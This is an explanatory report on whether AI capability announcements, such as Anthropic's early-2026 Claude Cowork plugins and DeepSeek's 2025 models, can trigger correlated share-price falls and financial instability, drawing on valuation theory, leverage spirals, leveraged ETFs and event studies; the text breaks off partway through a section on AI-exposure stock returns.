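# AI capability announcements, correlated market falls and financial stability

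## What counts as a capability announcement and as financial instability

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly announce that their systems can do something new. Since January 2025, some of these announcements have come just before steep falls in share prices, first of chip makers and, a year later, of software companies. A fall in share prices mostly hurts shareholders. In financial instability, losses or forced sales stop the financial system from lending, making payments or trading normally, so firms and households with no stake in AI suffer too. The question is whether news of an AI advance could lower the prices of so many assets at once that it causes financial instability.

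A capability announcement is public news, such as a model release, product launch or published result, that an AI system can do something new, or do something better or more cheaply than before. For example, on Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, an assistant that reads files, organises folders and drafts documents for office workers. The legal plugin covered contract review, compliance tracking and the sorting of non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The following Tuesday, the legal-information company Thomson Reuters fell 15.83%, its largest one-day drop on record (CNN, 2026). LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell 19.68%, the financial-data firm FactSet 10.51%, and Blue Owl, a financial firm with funds invested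 in software companies, 9.76%.

The plugins were four days old, so investors were reacting to what they expected customers to do, and analysts disagreed about that. In *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026), Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush said he did not expect large companies to leave their established suppliers for the plugins. The market strategist Ed Yardeni thought it was too soon to tell how useful the tools would be.

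### Three kinds of AI news

Much of the news that moves AI-related shares is unrelated to capability. Some of it concerns who pays for the data centres, on what terms, and whether the spending will earn a return. In late November 2026, for instance, the Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers, the large technology firms that build most of the data centres, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year. That is more than double the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from highly rated companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

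The remaining kind is warnings and policy news. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of grave dangers from AI, and critics in the US Congress suggested a compulsory "kill switch" and federal vetting of models. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) thought new rules could slow investment. At that point the warnings had done little visible damage to the stock market, with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, still up 11% for the year.

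Some items are hard to assign to one kind. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that disappointing news about AI adoption could lower earnings expectations across many assets and countries. Such news is best counted with financing and profits, because it concerns sales. A capability announcement can come out on the same day as a poor sales figure, and the two may push the same share price in opposite directions.

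The first reason to separate the kinds of news is that they can hit different firms. In February 2026 the heaviest losses fell on companies that sell software and data. On 5 November 2026, after the Democratic Party's gains in the US midterm elections, they fell on companies that supply the AI industry. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) gives losses of 9% for the chip maker Nvidia and 17% for its rival Advanced Micro Devices. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the election result would slow the building of data centres, and that they also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. These reasons concern policy and financing, and none involves a new model, so the episode should not be classed as a market reaction to an AI advance.

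The remedies also differ. Delaying a model release, for example, would not prevent a fall that began with doubts about data-centre debt. The obvious precaution against capability news is for lenders to check whether each borrower's product would survive a cheap AI substitute. Some financial firms already do this loan by loan, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Better disclosure would help with financing news, since the Bank also warns that firms may not know how much they have at stake in AI companies, directly and indirectly. Where investors fear a coming law, legislators can at least settle what it will require.

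Officials have discussed capability announcements, but less than the other two kinds. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named three ways in which AI investment could threaten stability: markets may overvalue the returns, profits may arrive late, or public trust may weaken. As reported, his list does not include the risk of a product working too well. In its July report, however, the Bank notes that new model releases can lead investors to reassess whether businesses in other sectors are sustainable, and it gives the software falls of early 2026 as an example.

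### Who loses and who gains from a new capability

A capability announcement can hurt incumbents, meaning companies whose product the new tool might replace. Software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, for example, sell software by subscription over the internet, often at a price per user. If a customer can build its own tools with AI, or needs fewer employees who use the software, it buys fewer subscriptions. A share is a claim on many years of profits, so even modest doubt about profits in later years can lower its price substantially today.

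Investors extend such doubts beyond direct competitors. Shares in the London Stock Exchange Group, which runs the exchange and sells financial data, fell 13% even though its business did not overlap with the plugins, according to interactive investor's *AI software sell-off*. This is correlated repricing, in which many assets fall together for a shared reason, in this case the suspicion that AI threatens data businesses in general.

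An advance can also hurt the AI industry's suppliers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and efficient models in January 2025, investors reasoned that AI developers might need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The fear did not last, and by October 2025 Nvidia had briefly become the first company worth $5 trillion, as CNN recounts. Cheaper AI can require fewer chips for each task but more chips overall if people use it for many more tasks.

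Some announcements help both groups. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic presented plugins that connect Claude to the products of software companies, including Salesforce, Intuit and FactSet, instead of bypassing them. SaaS shares jumped but did not recover their earlier losses, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. Four days earlier, Anthropic had announced a new security tool, and a sell-off in security software followed. A product that draws customers to existing software through an AI model can bring revenue to the software firm and more computing work to the chip maker's customers.

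AI progress can raise or lower share prices. The direction depends on whether a particular product replaces what a company sells, makes it more useful, or changes how much computing the world needs. An investor who holds both chip makers and software firms may find that gains on one offset losses on the other, but not when the news lowers expectations for both.

### What "billions wiped out" measures

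Headlines usually give the size of a market fall as a sum of money. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that an index of large US software companies lost $830 billion over six straight days of losses. The Straits Times headline on the November fall gives a figure of $2.5 trillion. These figures measure a real drop in market value, not an amount of cash lost.

A company's share price is the price at which its shares last traded, and its market value is that price multiplied by the number of shares in existence. If a company has one billion shares priced at $100 each, its market value is $100 billion. If 5 million of those shares then trade at $90 after bad news, its market value falls to $90 billion. Journalists can accurately report that the company lost $10 billion in market value, but the buyers paid only $450 million. The other 995 million shares were not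 traded, nobody received the $10 billion, and the company has as much money in the bank as before.

The Yale economist Robert Shiller told CBS News that a share price is only a "best guess" of what the stock is worth, set by the few people trading at that moment. He compared a fall in the price to an appraiser valuing a house at $400,000 and a week later at $350,000, although the house is the same and the owner has paid nobody the $50,000 difference.

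The change still leaves less money for people who have to sell their shares and for companies that want to raise money by issuing new ones. It also reduces the value of shares that borrowers have pledged as security for loans, which is how a change of opinion can start to cause trouble elsewhere.

US public equities were worth about $83 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Of that total, $830 billion is 1% and $2.5 trillion is 3%.

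An index combines the prices of a list of shares into one number. Most large indices weight each company by its market value, so the biggest companies affect the index most. According to the Bank of England, AI companies now make up around half of the S&P 500 by value, up from about a quarter in 2022. If that half fell by 9% and all other share prices stayed the same, the index would drop by 4.5%, which would look like a fall in the whole market.

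### Four stages from a price fall to instability

Central banks define financial stability by the services the financial system can still provide, and none of the three definitions cited here mentions the level of share prices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, considers a system stable when households, communities and businesses can get the financing they need even after adverse events. The ECB's *Spotlight on financial stability* (2016) lists everyday signs of stability: people can reach their bank accounts, businesses can pay and receive payment, investors can trade, and banks can refinance themselves. The Bank of England's *What is financial stability?* adds insurance and the management of savings.

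The Federal Reserve also distinguishes shocks, which nobody can predict well, from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that make a shock worse. A capability announcement is a shock. The same announcement could be harmless in a financial system with little debt but do great damage in one where many investors had borrowed to buy the same shares.

Four stages mark how far an episode has gone.

| Stage | What happens | What would show it |
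|---|---|---|
| 1. A sector is repriced | Investors lower their valuation of firms with a common exposure | The group falls by more than the market and stays down |
| 2. The whole market falls | Shares with no link to the news lose value too | Broad indices drop, and so do most stocks outside the sector |
| 3. Investors have to sell | Lenders, clients or fund rules compel sales | Margin calls, heavy withdrawals, sales of unrelated assets |
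| 4. Lending or funding is impaired | Sound borrowers cannot raise money, or only at very high rates | Credit spreads jump, bond sales fail, banks cut credit |

Repricing is a lasting change in what investors will pay, caused by a change in their expectations or required returns. Only later prices can confirm it, as Nvidia's recovery showed. It can also be well under way before any single announcement. The Star's *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that shares in RELX, owner of the legal database LexisNexis, had almost halved from their February 2025 peak by the Tuesday after the plugins came out. They fell 14% that day, so most of the decline came earlier.

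In the February episode, the sector's losses were far larger than the market's. Goodman reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 1.6%, while legal-data firms lost 13% or more. On 5 November, the S&P 500 lost 4.4% in a day, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), so that episode is a much better candidate for stage 2.

Even a large fall across the market can leave the financial system in working order, because the danger comes from what the fall sets off. Mishkin and White (2002), in *U.S. Stock Market Crashes and Their Aftermath*, studied fifteen US crashes over a century and concluded that the key problem for monetary policy makers is financial instability rather than the crash, even when a bubble may have burst. Similarly, the Bank of England says of AI shares that a fall in equities "in isolation" would be unlikely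 to threaten UK stability directly.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, is the main reason that a market fall has further effects. Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own, borrows $75 million and buys $100 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund still owes $75 million, so its own stake shrinks from $25 million to $15 million, a loss of 40%. It held four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own and now holds six. Its lender may make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the fund has no spare cash and must return to a ratio of four to one, it has to sell $30 million of its remaining $90 million of shares, whatever its managers think they are worth.

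Such sales push prices down further and can trigger margin calls for other funds. They also spread to assets that have nothing to do with AI, because a fund that needs cash sells what it can. The Bank of England is particularly worried that hedge funds with losses on shares would cut their holdings of government bonds. A fund without any debt can come under the same pressure if its investors can withdraw their money at short notice and its assets are slow to sell.

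Stage 4 is clearest in credit spreads. A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays over a government bond of the same maturity. If the government borrows at 4% and the company at 5.5%, the spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. A wider spread means investors expect more defaults or want more compensation for the risk. In a Bank of England scenario in which US shares fall by 45%, corporate spreads widen by 350 basis points, which would add $35 million a year to the interest on each new $1 billion borrowed. The wider spreads account for about half of the resulting damage to UK output, and the fall in shares for about 36%.

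However, one company's spread is weak evidence of Stage 4, which requires lenders to pull back from borrowers in general, including sound ones. Reuters reported that the price of insurance against default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record on 5 November, but that shows concern about one heavily watched borrower.

Only stages 3 and 4 threaten stability, and an episode need not pass through the others in order. Banks that own few AI shares may still take losses through the funds they lend to, a link that the ECB stresses for the euro area. Lenders to software companies are exposed more directly, because their loans can go bad if AI products take away the borrowers' customers, even while the broad market is still rising.

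## Theory: how one piece of news can reprice many assets and force sales

A share entitles its owner to a company's future dividends. Its price therefore depends on how large investors expect those dividends to be, and on the return they require for waiting and taking risk. The simplest valuation formula assumes that dividends grow at the same rate for ever:

P = D / (r − g)

P is the price, D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the expected growth rate of dividends, which must be lower than r. The formula adds up all future dividends, giving less weight to those further in the future. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the price is D/0.04, or 25 times the dividend. If investors then lower their growth forecast to 4% because of some news, the price drops to D/0.05, or 20 times the dividend. The price can therefore fall by 20% without any panic, loss of customers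 or change in next year's dividend.

The fall is so large because most of a growing company's value comes from dividends far in the future. In this example, dividends more than ten years away account for about 69% of the original price. If the company lost all of next year's dividend and nothing else, its price would fall by less than 4%. The price of a slow-growing company is less sensitive to a cut in expected growth. With expected growth of 1%, the price starts at 12.5 times the dividend, and cutting expected growth by one percentage point lowers the price by 11%.

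Investors can mark a share down without being convinced by the news. If they see an even chance that growth will be 4% instead of 5%, a reasonable price is 22.5 times the dividend, halfway between 20 and 25. The share falls by 10% at once, and later moves up to 25 or down to 20 times the dividend as the growth rate becomes clear.

Many assets reprice together when their valuations rest on the same assumption. Investors might expect fast growth from 50 software companies because they think customers cannot easily build such tools themselves. One AI product that casts doubt on this belief lowers the expected growth rate, g, for all 50. Owning many companies limits the damage from a lawsuit or a failed product, which usually hurts only one of them, but it does not protect an investor when the assumption behind all 50 valuations is wrong.

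A higher required return can have the same effect. If r rises from 9% to 10% while g stays at 5%, the price again falls from 25 to 20 times the dividend. A change in r can affect companies whose business has nothing to do with AI, because investors may ask for a higher return on all shares when the world looks riskier.

### Why an invention can lower the value of existing firms

A technology that raises productivity and makes people richer on the whole can still lower the stock market at first. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, explain this by the order in which losses and gains reach the market. In their model, new capital destroys the value of old capital only after a delay, but investors foresee this and sell shares in the old companies right away. The companies that will profit from the technology are still private or do not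 exist yet, so no stock index includes their gains. The market recovers years later, when these companies list their shares.

One example is the United States in the 1970s. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of the US stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed low for a decade. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, but Microsoft did not list its shares until 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

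Jovanovic disputes the common view that the oil shock of 1973 caused the slump, arguing that higher oil prices should have hurt current earnings more than distant ones, whereas share prices fell much further than current output. Shares in oil-intensive industries also did no worse than others, while the industries that used information technology most did worst. The comparison between industries is good evidence, because a general loss of confidence would not obviously produce that pattern. It is harder to believe that investors foresaw the computer age by early 1973, as the working-paper version, *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2000), openly assumes. The paper also assumes that incumbents resisted the technology and that for years takeovers failed to remove the badly run ones.

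The assumption about resistance matters most for AI. A software company that builds an AI model into its own product may keep its customers, so investors would have little reason to mark down its shares for long. If it cannot adapt, the loss will last. Even so, a fall in a stock index may overstate the harm to the economy when the AI developer that gains is a private company, because the index excludes that gain.

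Investors who know that inventions can do this will want compensation for the risk. Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, model an economy in which older and younger generations coexist. Innovation lets new competitors in, which cuts existing firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The losers cannot insure themselves by trading with the winners, because many of the winners are too young to trade or not yet born. In the model, this danger is called displacement risk. Investors cannot remove it by spreading their money across all existing firms, because the same entrants threaten every one of those firms.

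An earlier version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2009), adds that companies able to profit from innovation offer some protection. Investors should therefore be willing to pay more for these companies' shares and accept a lower average return, much as people pay for insurance. The protection is incomplete if most of the gains go to founders. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) points out that new firms account for a significant part of the growth in total market value, and that a small part of the population receives the gains from creating them.

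Economists disagree about who loses besides existing shareholders. In the model of Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013, *Technological Innovation*), better machines benefit workers but displace existing firms, whereas Gârleanu and colleagues count older workers among the losers. Existing shareholders lose in both models, which is what matters for share prices. An AI release that makes an industry look easier to enter could both lower expected growth and raise the required return. If each moves by half a percentage point, the price in the example falls from 25 to 20 times the dividend.

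### How a technology's risk reaches the whole market

Displacement explains why incumbents fall, but the innovators' own shares have often crashed too. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how this can happen even if all investors are rational. In their model, a tiny new economy tries out a technology of unknown productivity alongside a large old economy. Investors learn how productive the technology is by watching the new economy. The old economy adopts it only if the expected productivity gain becomes large enough to justify the cost and risk.

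As long as adoption of the technology is unlikely, a disappointment would hurt only the few companies that use it. Investors can nearly eliminate that risk by holding many other shares, so they require little extra return. Once adoption becomes likely, everyone's wealth depends on how well the technology works. Holding many other shares no longer protects investors, so they require a higher return on the innovators' shares and, to a lesser extent, on all other shares.

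Good news about the technology raises expected profits, which pushes prices up, but it also makes adoption more likely, which raises the required return and pushes prices down. Suppose the news lifts g from 5% to 5.5% and r from 9% to 10%. The price falls from 25 to about 22 times the dividend, although the outlook for profits has improved. In the model, innovators' shares usually rise at first because the effect on profits is stronger, then fall as the effect of the higher required return overtakes it. Old-economy shares generally drift down from the start.

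In the model, the logarithm of the innovators' market value, relative to the capital they use, includes the term ½A²σ², where σ² measures uncertainty about the technology and A depends on how many years remain. This term raises the price because, with compound growth, a good surprise adds more value than an equally large bad surprise takes away. If the whole economy adopts the technology, the term becomes ½A²σ²(1 − 2γ), where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. With the paper's value of γ = 4, the multiplier in brackets is −7, so uncertainty now lowers the price.

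In 50,000 simulated histories of this economy, only about 2% ended in adoption. In those, the fall in the innovators' ratio of market value to book value took five years on average, and less than 1.7 years in one case out of twenty. The model is therefore better at explaining a long slump than a one-day crash. Investors in the model never expect prices to fall. The pattern looks like a foolish bubble in hindsight because historians study the few technologies that succeeded.

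Pástor and Veronesi found some support for their account in the internet boom. The Nasdaq's beta, its sensitivity to moves in the whole market, doubled between 1997 and 2002. In the case of AI, displacement should hurt the companies that the technology replaces and may help listed companies that sell it. The higher required return in Pástor and Veronesi's theory should instead lower both groups, with the innovators falling most. The concentrated losses among software and data companies in February 2026 look more like displacement.

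*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares had moved with growth in AI use. It measures that growth with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares in the fifth of companies with the most positive exposure returned 0.6 percentage points a week more than shares in the fifth with the least positive exposure.

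If this gap is a reward for risk, it supports Pástor and Veronesi and counts against the idea that investors accept low returns on AI's winners as a form of insurance. But 0.6 points a week is about 31 points a year, which seems far too large to be an ordinary reward for risk. Investors were probably also changing their minds about which companies AI would help, a possibility that Borri and colleagues raise. More than half of the gap remained when they left out the weeks in which leading developers released models, so much of the repricing apparently happens without a release.

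### Investors who wait for a signal

The models above assume that prices match what well-informed investors believe. In the model in *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), by contrast, professional investors keep shares they know are overpriced.

Enthusiastic buyers push the price up faster than the value of the business justifies. Professionals notice the overpricing one after another, starting at a date none of them knows, so they can't tell whether they have noticed early or late. The price crashes only once professionals have sold as much as the enthusiasts can buy. A professional therefore risks missing large gains by selling long before the crash, or being caught in it by waiting too long.

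A professional investor can weigh the gain from holding overpriced shares against the risk of a crash. Suppose the shares rise by 20% a year, a safe investment pays 5%, and a crash would take 30% off the share price. Holding the shares earns an extra 15 percentage points a year, so it is worthwhile until the risk of a crash reaches 50% a year (15 divided by 30). A fund manager who is certain that a share is overpriced can therefore still have good reason to hold it for a long time. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, on staying too long in internet stocks: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

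A public event can lead investors with these scattered doubts to sell on the same day. Suppose the price collapses once professionals have sold 30% of the shares, and investors holding 40% already have doubts but plan to sell on different dates over the coming year. If each expects the others to sell after a certain event, all of them will try to sell when it happens, and the price will collapse. This can happen even if the event reveals nothing about the value of the shares. A sharp fall in the price can also be such an event, so one fall may cause another.

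Sometimes too few investors sell to bring the price down. Investors then learn that doubts were less common than they had feared, and those who sold buy their shares back. According to the paper, a failed attack of this kind strengthens the bubble for a while.

Capability announcements are plausible signals, since they have a date and the press covers them widely. This could help explain why 11 plugins for office workers preceded such large losses. But nobody can use the theory to predict which news will matter. Abreu and Brunnermeier mention that US trade figures moved markets in the 1980s, while in the late 1990s investors ignored them and watched the statements of Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve. Their model even allows an outcome in which everyone ignores such events. Because the theory allows investors either to react to news or to ignore it, one large fall after minor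 news cannot confirm it.

This explanation also applies only where prices were too high to begin with. That is a reasonable suspicion about chip makers after a long boom, but the explanation is weaker for a company like RELX, whose shares had been falling for most of the year before the plugins appeared.

### Borrowed money and forced selling

Investors in these models choose to sell. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, studies traders who have to sell because they can no longer fund their positions. Market liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell an asset without moving its price, and funding liquidity is how easily they can obtain money. Each depends on the other, because traders need money to buy what others sell, and lenders lend more freely against collateral that is easy to sell.

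The indebted fund described earlier held $4 of stock for each dollar of its own, a leverage of 4. If it has $100 of stock and the price falls by 5%, its own money shrinks from $25 to $20. At the same leverage, $20 supports only $80 of stock, so the fund has to sell $15 of its remaining $95, three times what it lost.

The sale may lower the price again. If the stock falls by another 1%, the fund loses 80 cents on its remaining $80 and has to sell a further $2.40. Here the rounds of selling shrink quickly, but they grow if there are so few buyers that each $3 of sales lowers the value of the fund's remaining stock by more than $1. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this feedback a loss spiral.

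A margin spiral can make the forced sales larger. The margin is the share of a position that the fund must pay for with its own money, 25% in this example. If the lender raises it to a third after the first fall, the fund's $20 supports only $60 of stock, and it has to sell $35 instead of $15. Traders may also cut their borrowing even when lenders don't require it. Adrian and Shin found that the leverage of financial intermediaries is strongly procyclical, meaning it rises in good times and falls in bad ones. A calculation that keeps leverage at 4 may therefore understate how much intermediaries sell.

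Lenders raise margins because they often cannot tell why a price has fallen. If they knew that buyers were only briefly absent, they could even reduce margins, since the low price would provide a safety cushion. When they are unsure, they take a large move as a sign that more large moves are coming. In the model, this problem arises for assets whose true value is hard to determine. AI news can make many companies hard to value at once, as when analysts disagreed about whether large firms would replace their software with the plugins.

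The model also shows which unrelated assets are affected most when funds in need of cash sell what they can. How far an asset's price can move from its true value depends on its margin multiplied by the cost of scarce funding, which is the same for every asset the traders deal in. When that cost rises, all of these assets become harder to sell, especially those with high margins. A share with a margin of $30 is affected six times as much as a bond with a margin of $5.

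The size of the first loss is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Brunnermeier's *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* contrasts several hundred billion dollars of bad mortgage loans with the $8 trillion that the US stock market lost in a year. The damage depends more on how close traders are to the limit of what they can borrow. A moderate loss hardly affects the market when traders have plenty of spare money, but a similar loss can make buyers disappear suddenly when traders are near that limit.

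Investors without debt could stop a spiral by buying cheap assets, but they may hesitate. Abreu and Brunnermeier cite Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1997 argument that a fund manager who buys too early has to report losses while the price is still falling. Clients may respond by withdrawing their money, which forces the manager to sell at a loss. Managers who foresee this buy less than they would like.

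### Funds that have to trade every day

Leveraged exchange-traded funds sell after a fall even if no lender asks them to. They promise a multiple of an asset's daily return, and they have to adjust their holdings each day to keep that promise. Cheng and Madhavan (2009), in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds*, derive a rule for the size of the adjustment:

trade = L(L − 1) × return × assets

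L is the promised multiple, and "assets" means the fund's own money at the start of the day. A negative result is a sale.

A fund with $10 billion that promises double the shares' daily return needs $20 billion of exposure to them, which it usually obtains through contracts with banks. If the shares fall by 10%, the exposure shrinks to $18 billion and the fund loses $2 billion. It now has $8 billion and needs only $16 billion of exposure, so it must sell $2 billion. The rule also gives the correct figure of $15 for the indebted fund in the earlier example (4 × 3 × 5% × $25).

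An inverse fund promises the opposite of the shares' daily return, so it makes money when they fall. Even so, it trades in the same direction as ordinary leveraged funds. Suppose an inverse fund has $10 billion and an equally large bet against the shares. After a 10% fall, it has $11 billion, but its bet is worth only $9 billion. To keep its promise the next day, it needs an $11 billion bet, so it has to sell another $2 billion.

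| Promised daily return | L | L(L − 1) | Trade by a $10 billion fund after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2 | 2 | Sells $2 billion |
| Triple | 3 | 6 | Sells $6 billion |
| Opposite | −1 | 2 | Sells $2 billion |
| Double the opposite | −2 | 6 | Sells $6 billion |

After a 10% rise, all four funds would buy the same amounts. They trade mostly near the end of the day, when they know how large the adjustment must be. When prices fall, other traders can estimate the funds' sales and sell first, which may make the fall steeper. *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?* (Tuzun, 2013) likens this to portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall that contributed to the crash of October 1987.

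The rule gives the trade a fund would make if investors neither added nor withdrew money. In the first example, the fund had $8 billion left and $18 billion of exposure. If investors add $1 billion because they expect a recovery, the fund has $9 billion and needs $18 billion of exposure, so it sells nothing. Ivanov and Lenkey (2018), in *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, studied US share funds from 2006 to 2014 and found that investors' flows into and out of the funds substantially reduced the need to trade, even in periods of severe stress.

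Their data end before the first funds that track a single company started in the United States in 2022. AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, considers concentration more important than leverage alone. A fund that tracks one chip maker sells only that company's shares, instead of spreading its sales over hundreds of companies as a broad index fund does. Many of the new funds track semiconductor and AI companies, and leveraged funds as a whole held close to $200 billion by mid-2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If capability news hits such a company's shares, they may fall further by the close than the news alone would justify.

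### Telling the explanations apart

Prices can fall after an AI announcement because investors revalue assets, overreact or are forced to sell. Later price movements and the range of assets that fell give some indication of the cause.

| Explanation | What happens to prices later | Which assets fall |
|---|---|---|
| Revaluation | On average they stay down | Those whose profits or risks the news has changed |
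| Overreaction | They recover without fresh good news | Those that investors connect with the news |
| Forced selling | They often recover once the selling ends | Also unrelated assets with the same owners |

The most useful way to detect forced selling is to compare shares that indebted funds own with similar shares that they don't. For example, indebted funds might hold many software shares and also shares in a few drug companies. If those drug shares fall after a software announcement while similar ones outside the funds' portfolios do not, forced selling is the likely cause. A general fall in drug shares would be much weaker evidence, because investors may require a higher return on all shares. Pástor and Veronesi expect this to happen as a technology spreads through the economy, even if no investors have borrowed.

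Looking for falls in unrelated assets can also miss forced selling. A leveraged exchange-traded fund sells only the shares it tracks, so its sales are limited to companies already in the news. A fall that speeds up near the close and partly reverses the next morning would be better evidence of forced selling.

A price can fall and then recover without investors having overreacted. In the earlier example, investors who saw an even chance of slower growth were right to lower the price from 25 to 22.5 times the dividend, and would be right to raise it to 25 if the danger passed. The danger will pass in half of such cases, and the initial fall will then look like a mistake. Reversals point to overreaction only if they outweigh further falls across many announcements. A price may also recover because of later news. By the time Nvidia regained its losses of January 2025, investors had months of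 new information about demand for chips.

Bubbles make both a lasting fall and a recovery hard to interpret. In the model of Abreu and Brunnermeier, a trivial announcement can end a bubble, and the price then stays down because it was too high before. The lasting fall is therefore no evidence of how important the announcement was. If the selling fails to end the bubble, the price recovers to a level that is still too high, so the recovery does not show that the sellers were wrong about the shares. Forced selling can also cause lasting losses if it bankrupts a company that would otherwise have found a lender.

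Ordinary price movements make it hard to tell whether a fall later reversed. A share that typically moves by 3% a day can easily drift by about 24% over three months for unrelated reasons, so a 5% reversal would be undetectable in a single company. Averaging over many companies helps little when they all fell on the same day for the same reason, because together they amount to little more than one observation. More announcements would give researchers better evidence, but a lender has to decide on the afternoon of the fall whether to raise a fund's margin.

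## Event studies of AI releases and stock prices

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall on the day of an AI release may have nothing to do with the release. In an event study, economists estimate how a share would normally have moved that day, given what the market did, and treat the remaining movement as the reaction to the news. Over many companies or releases, this can indicate which businesses investors expect AI to help or harm. The method is less suited to measuring danger to the financial system, because it removes the market-wide fall.

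### How the method works

The researcher picks the date on which the news came out and an event window, the days around that date when prices may have reacted. The window [−1, +1], for example, runs from the trading day before the event to the trading day after it. An earlier period, the estimation window, shows how the share normally behaves. Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* used 120 trading days that ended 20 days before the release, so that early reactions would not distort this baseline.

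With the data from the estimation window, the researcher fits the market model:

R = α + βRₘ + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and Rₘ is the market's. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and ε is the rest of the share's return that day.

Suppose a share has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. On a day when the market falls by 1%, the model predicts a fall of 1.2%. If the share falls by 7%, its abnormal return is −7% − (−1.2%) = −5.8%. If the share rises by 1% the next day while the market rises by 0.5%, the abnormal return for that day is 0.4%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the two, −5.4%.

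To judge whether chance could explain such a result, researchers compare it with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, a fall of 5.8% is nearly three standard deviations, which is unusual. For an average over many companies or events, researchers usually use the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary by chance. They normally call a result significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2, because chance alone would produce such a value only about one time in 20.

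Many studies also subtract the returns typical of certain kinds of company, such as small firms, profitable firms or firms whose shares have recently risen. Without these factor adjustments, a good week for large, profitable companies could look like a reaction to an AI model released that week.

No adjustment captures normal returns perfectly. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) warns that abnormal returns are generally unreliable as estimates of what an event caused, and that the errors build up over long windows. An error of 0.05 percentage points a day adds up to only 0.1 points over two days, but to 1 point over 20. One alternative is a synthetic control, a mix of other shares that together closely tracked the company's past share price.

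### Which companies gain when a new model comes out

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, made the first estimates of this kind for generative AI, using the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used an OpenAI model to classify 19,265 descriptions of work tasks by whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes. They then used millions of public employee profiles to work out how much of each company's work consisted of such tasks.

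In the two weeks after the launch, shares in the fifth of companies with the most exposed workforces outperformed shares in the fifth with the least exposed by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. A revised version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues puts the total gap at 5%. The gap was about as large among companies in the same industry, so it did not simply reflect gains in technology shares.

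Share prices fell in some industries, including finance, although the more exposed financial firms did better than the others. In real estate, the more exposed firms did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them. The overall gap between the most and least exposed companies kept widening, to more than 9% by the end of March 2023. Anyone could try the product on the first day, but investors may have needed months to work out what it meant. Later news, including the release of GPT-4 in mid-March, could also have widened the gap.

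Terada's *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* found no statistically significant effect of ChatGPT's release on the share prices of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. This is compatible with a difference between large groups of companies, because ordinary price fluctuations can easily hide such a difference in a sample of five.

### Twenty-nine releases by leading developers

Borri and colleagues covered many more releases and defined exposure differently. From the OpenRouter data they calculated weekly growth in the amount of text that AI models processed, the money customers spent, and the number of users. They combined these into one index, giving most weight to the amount of text. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technical than average.

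Each week, Borri and colleagues sorted about 3,400 US companies into fifths by how their shares had moved with this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. A company counts as positively exposed if its shares tended to do well in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast.

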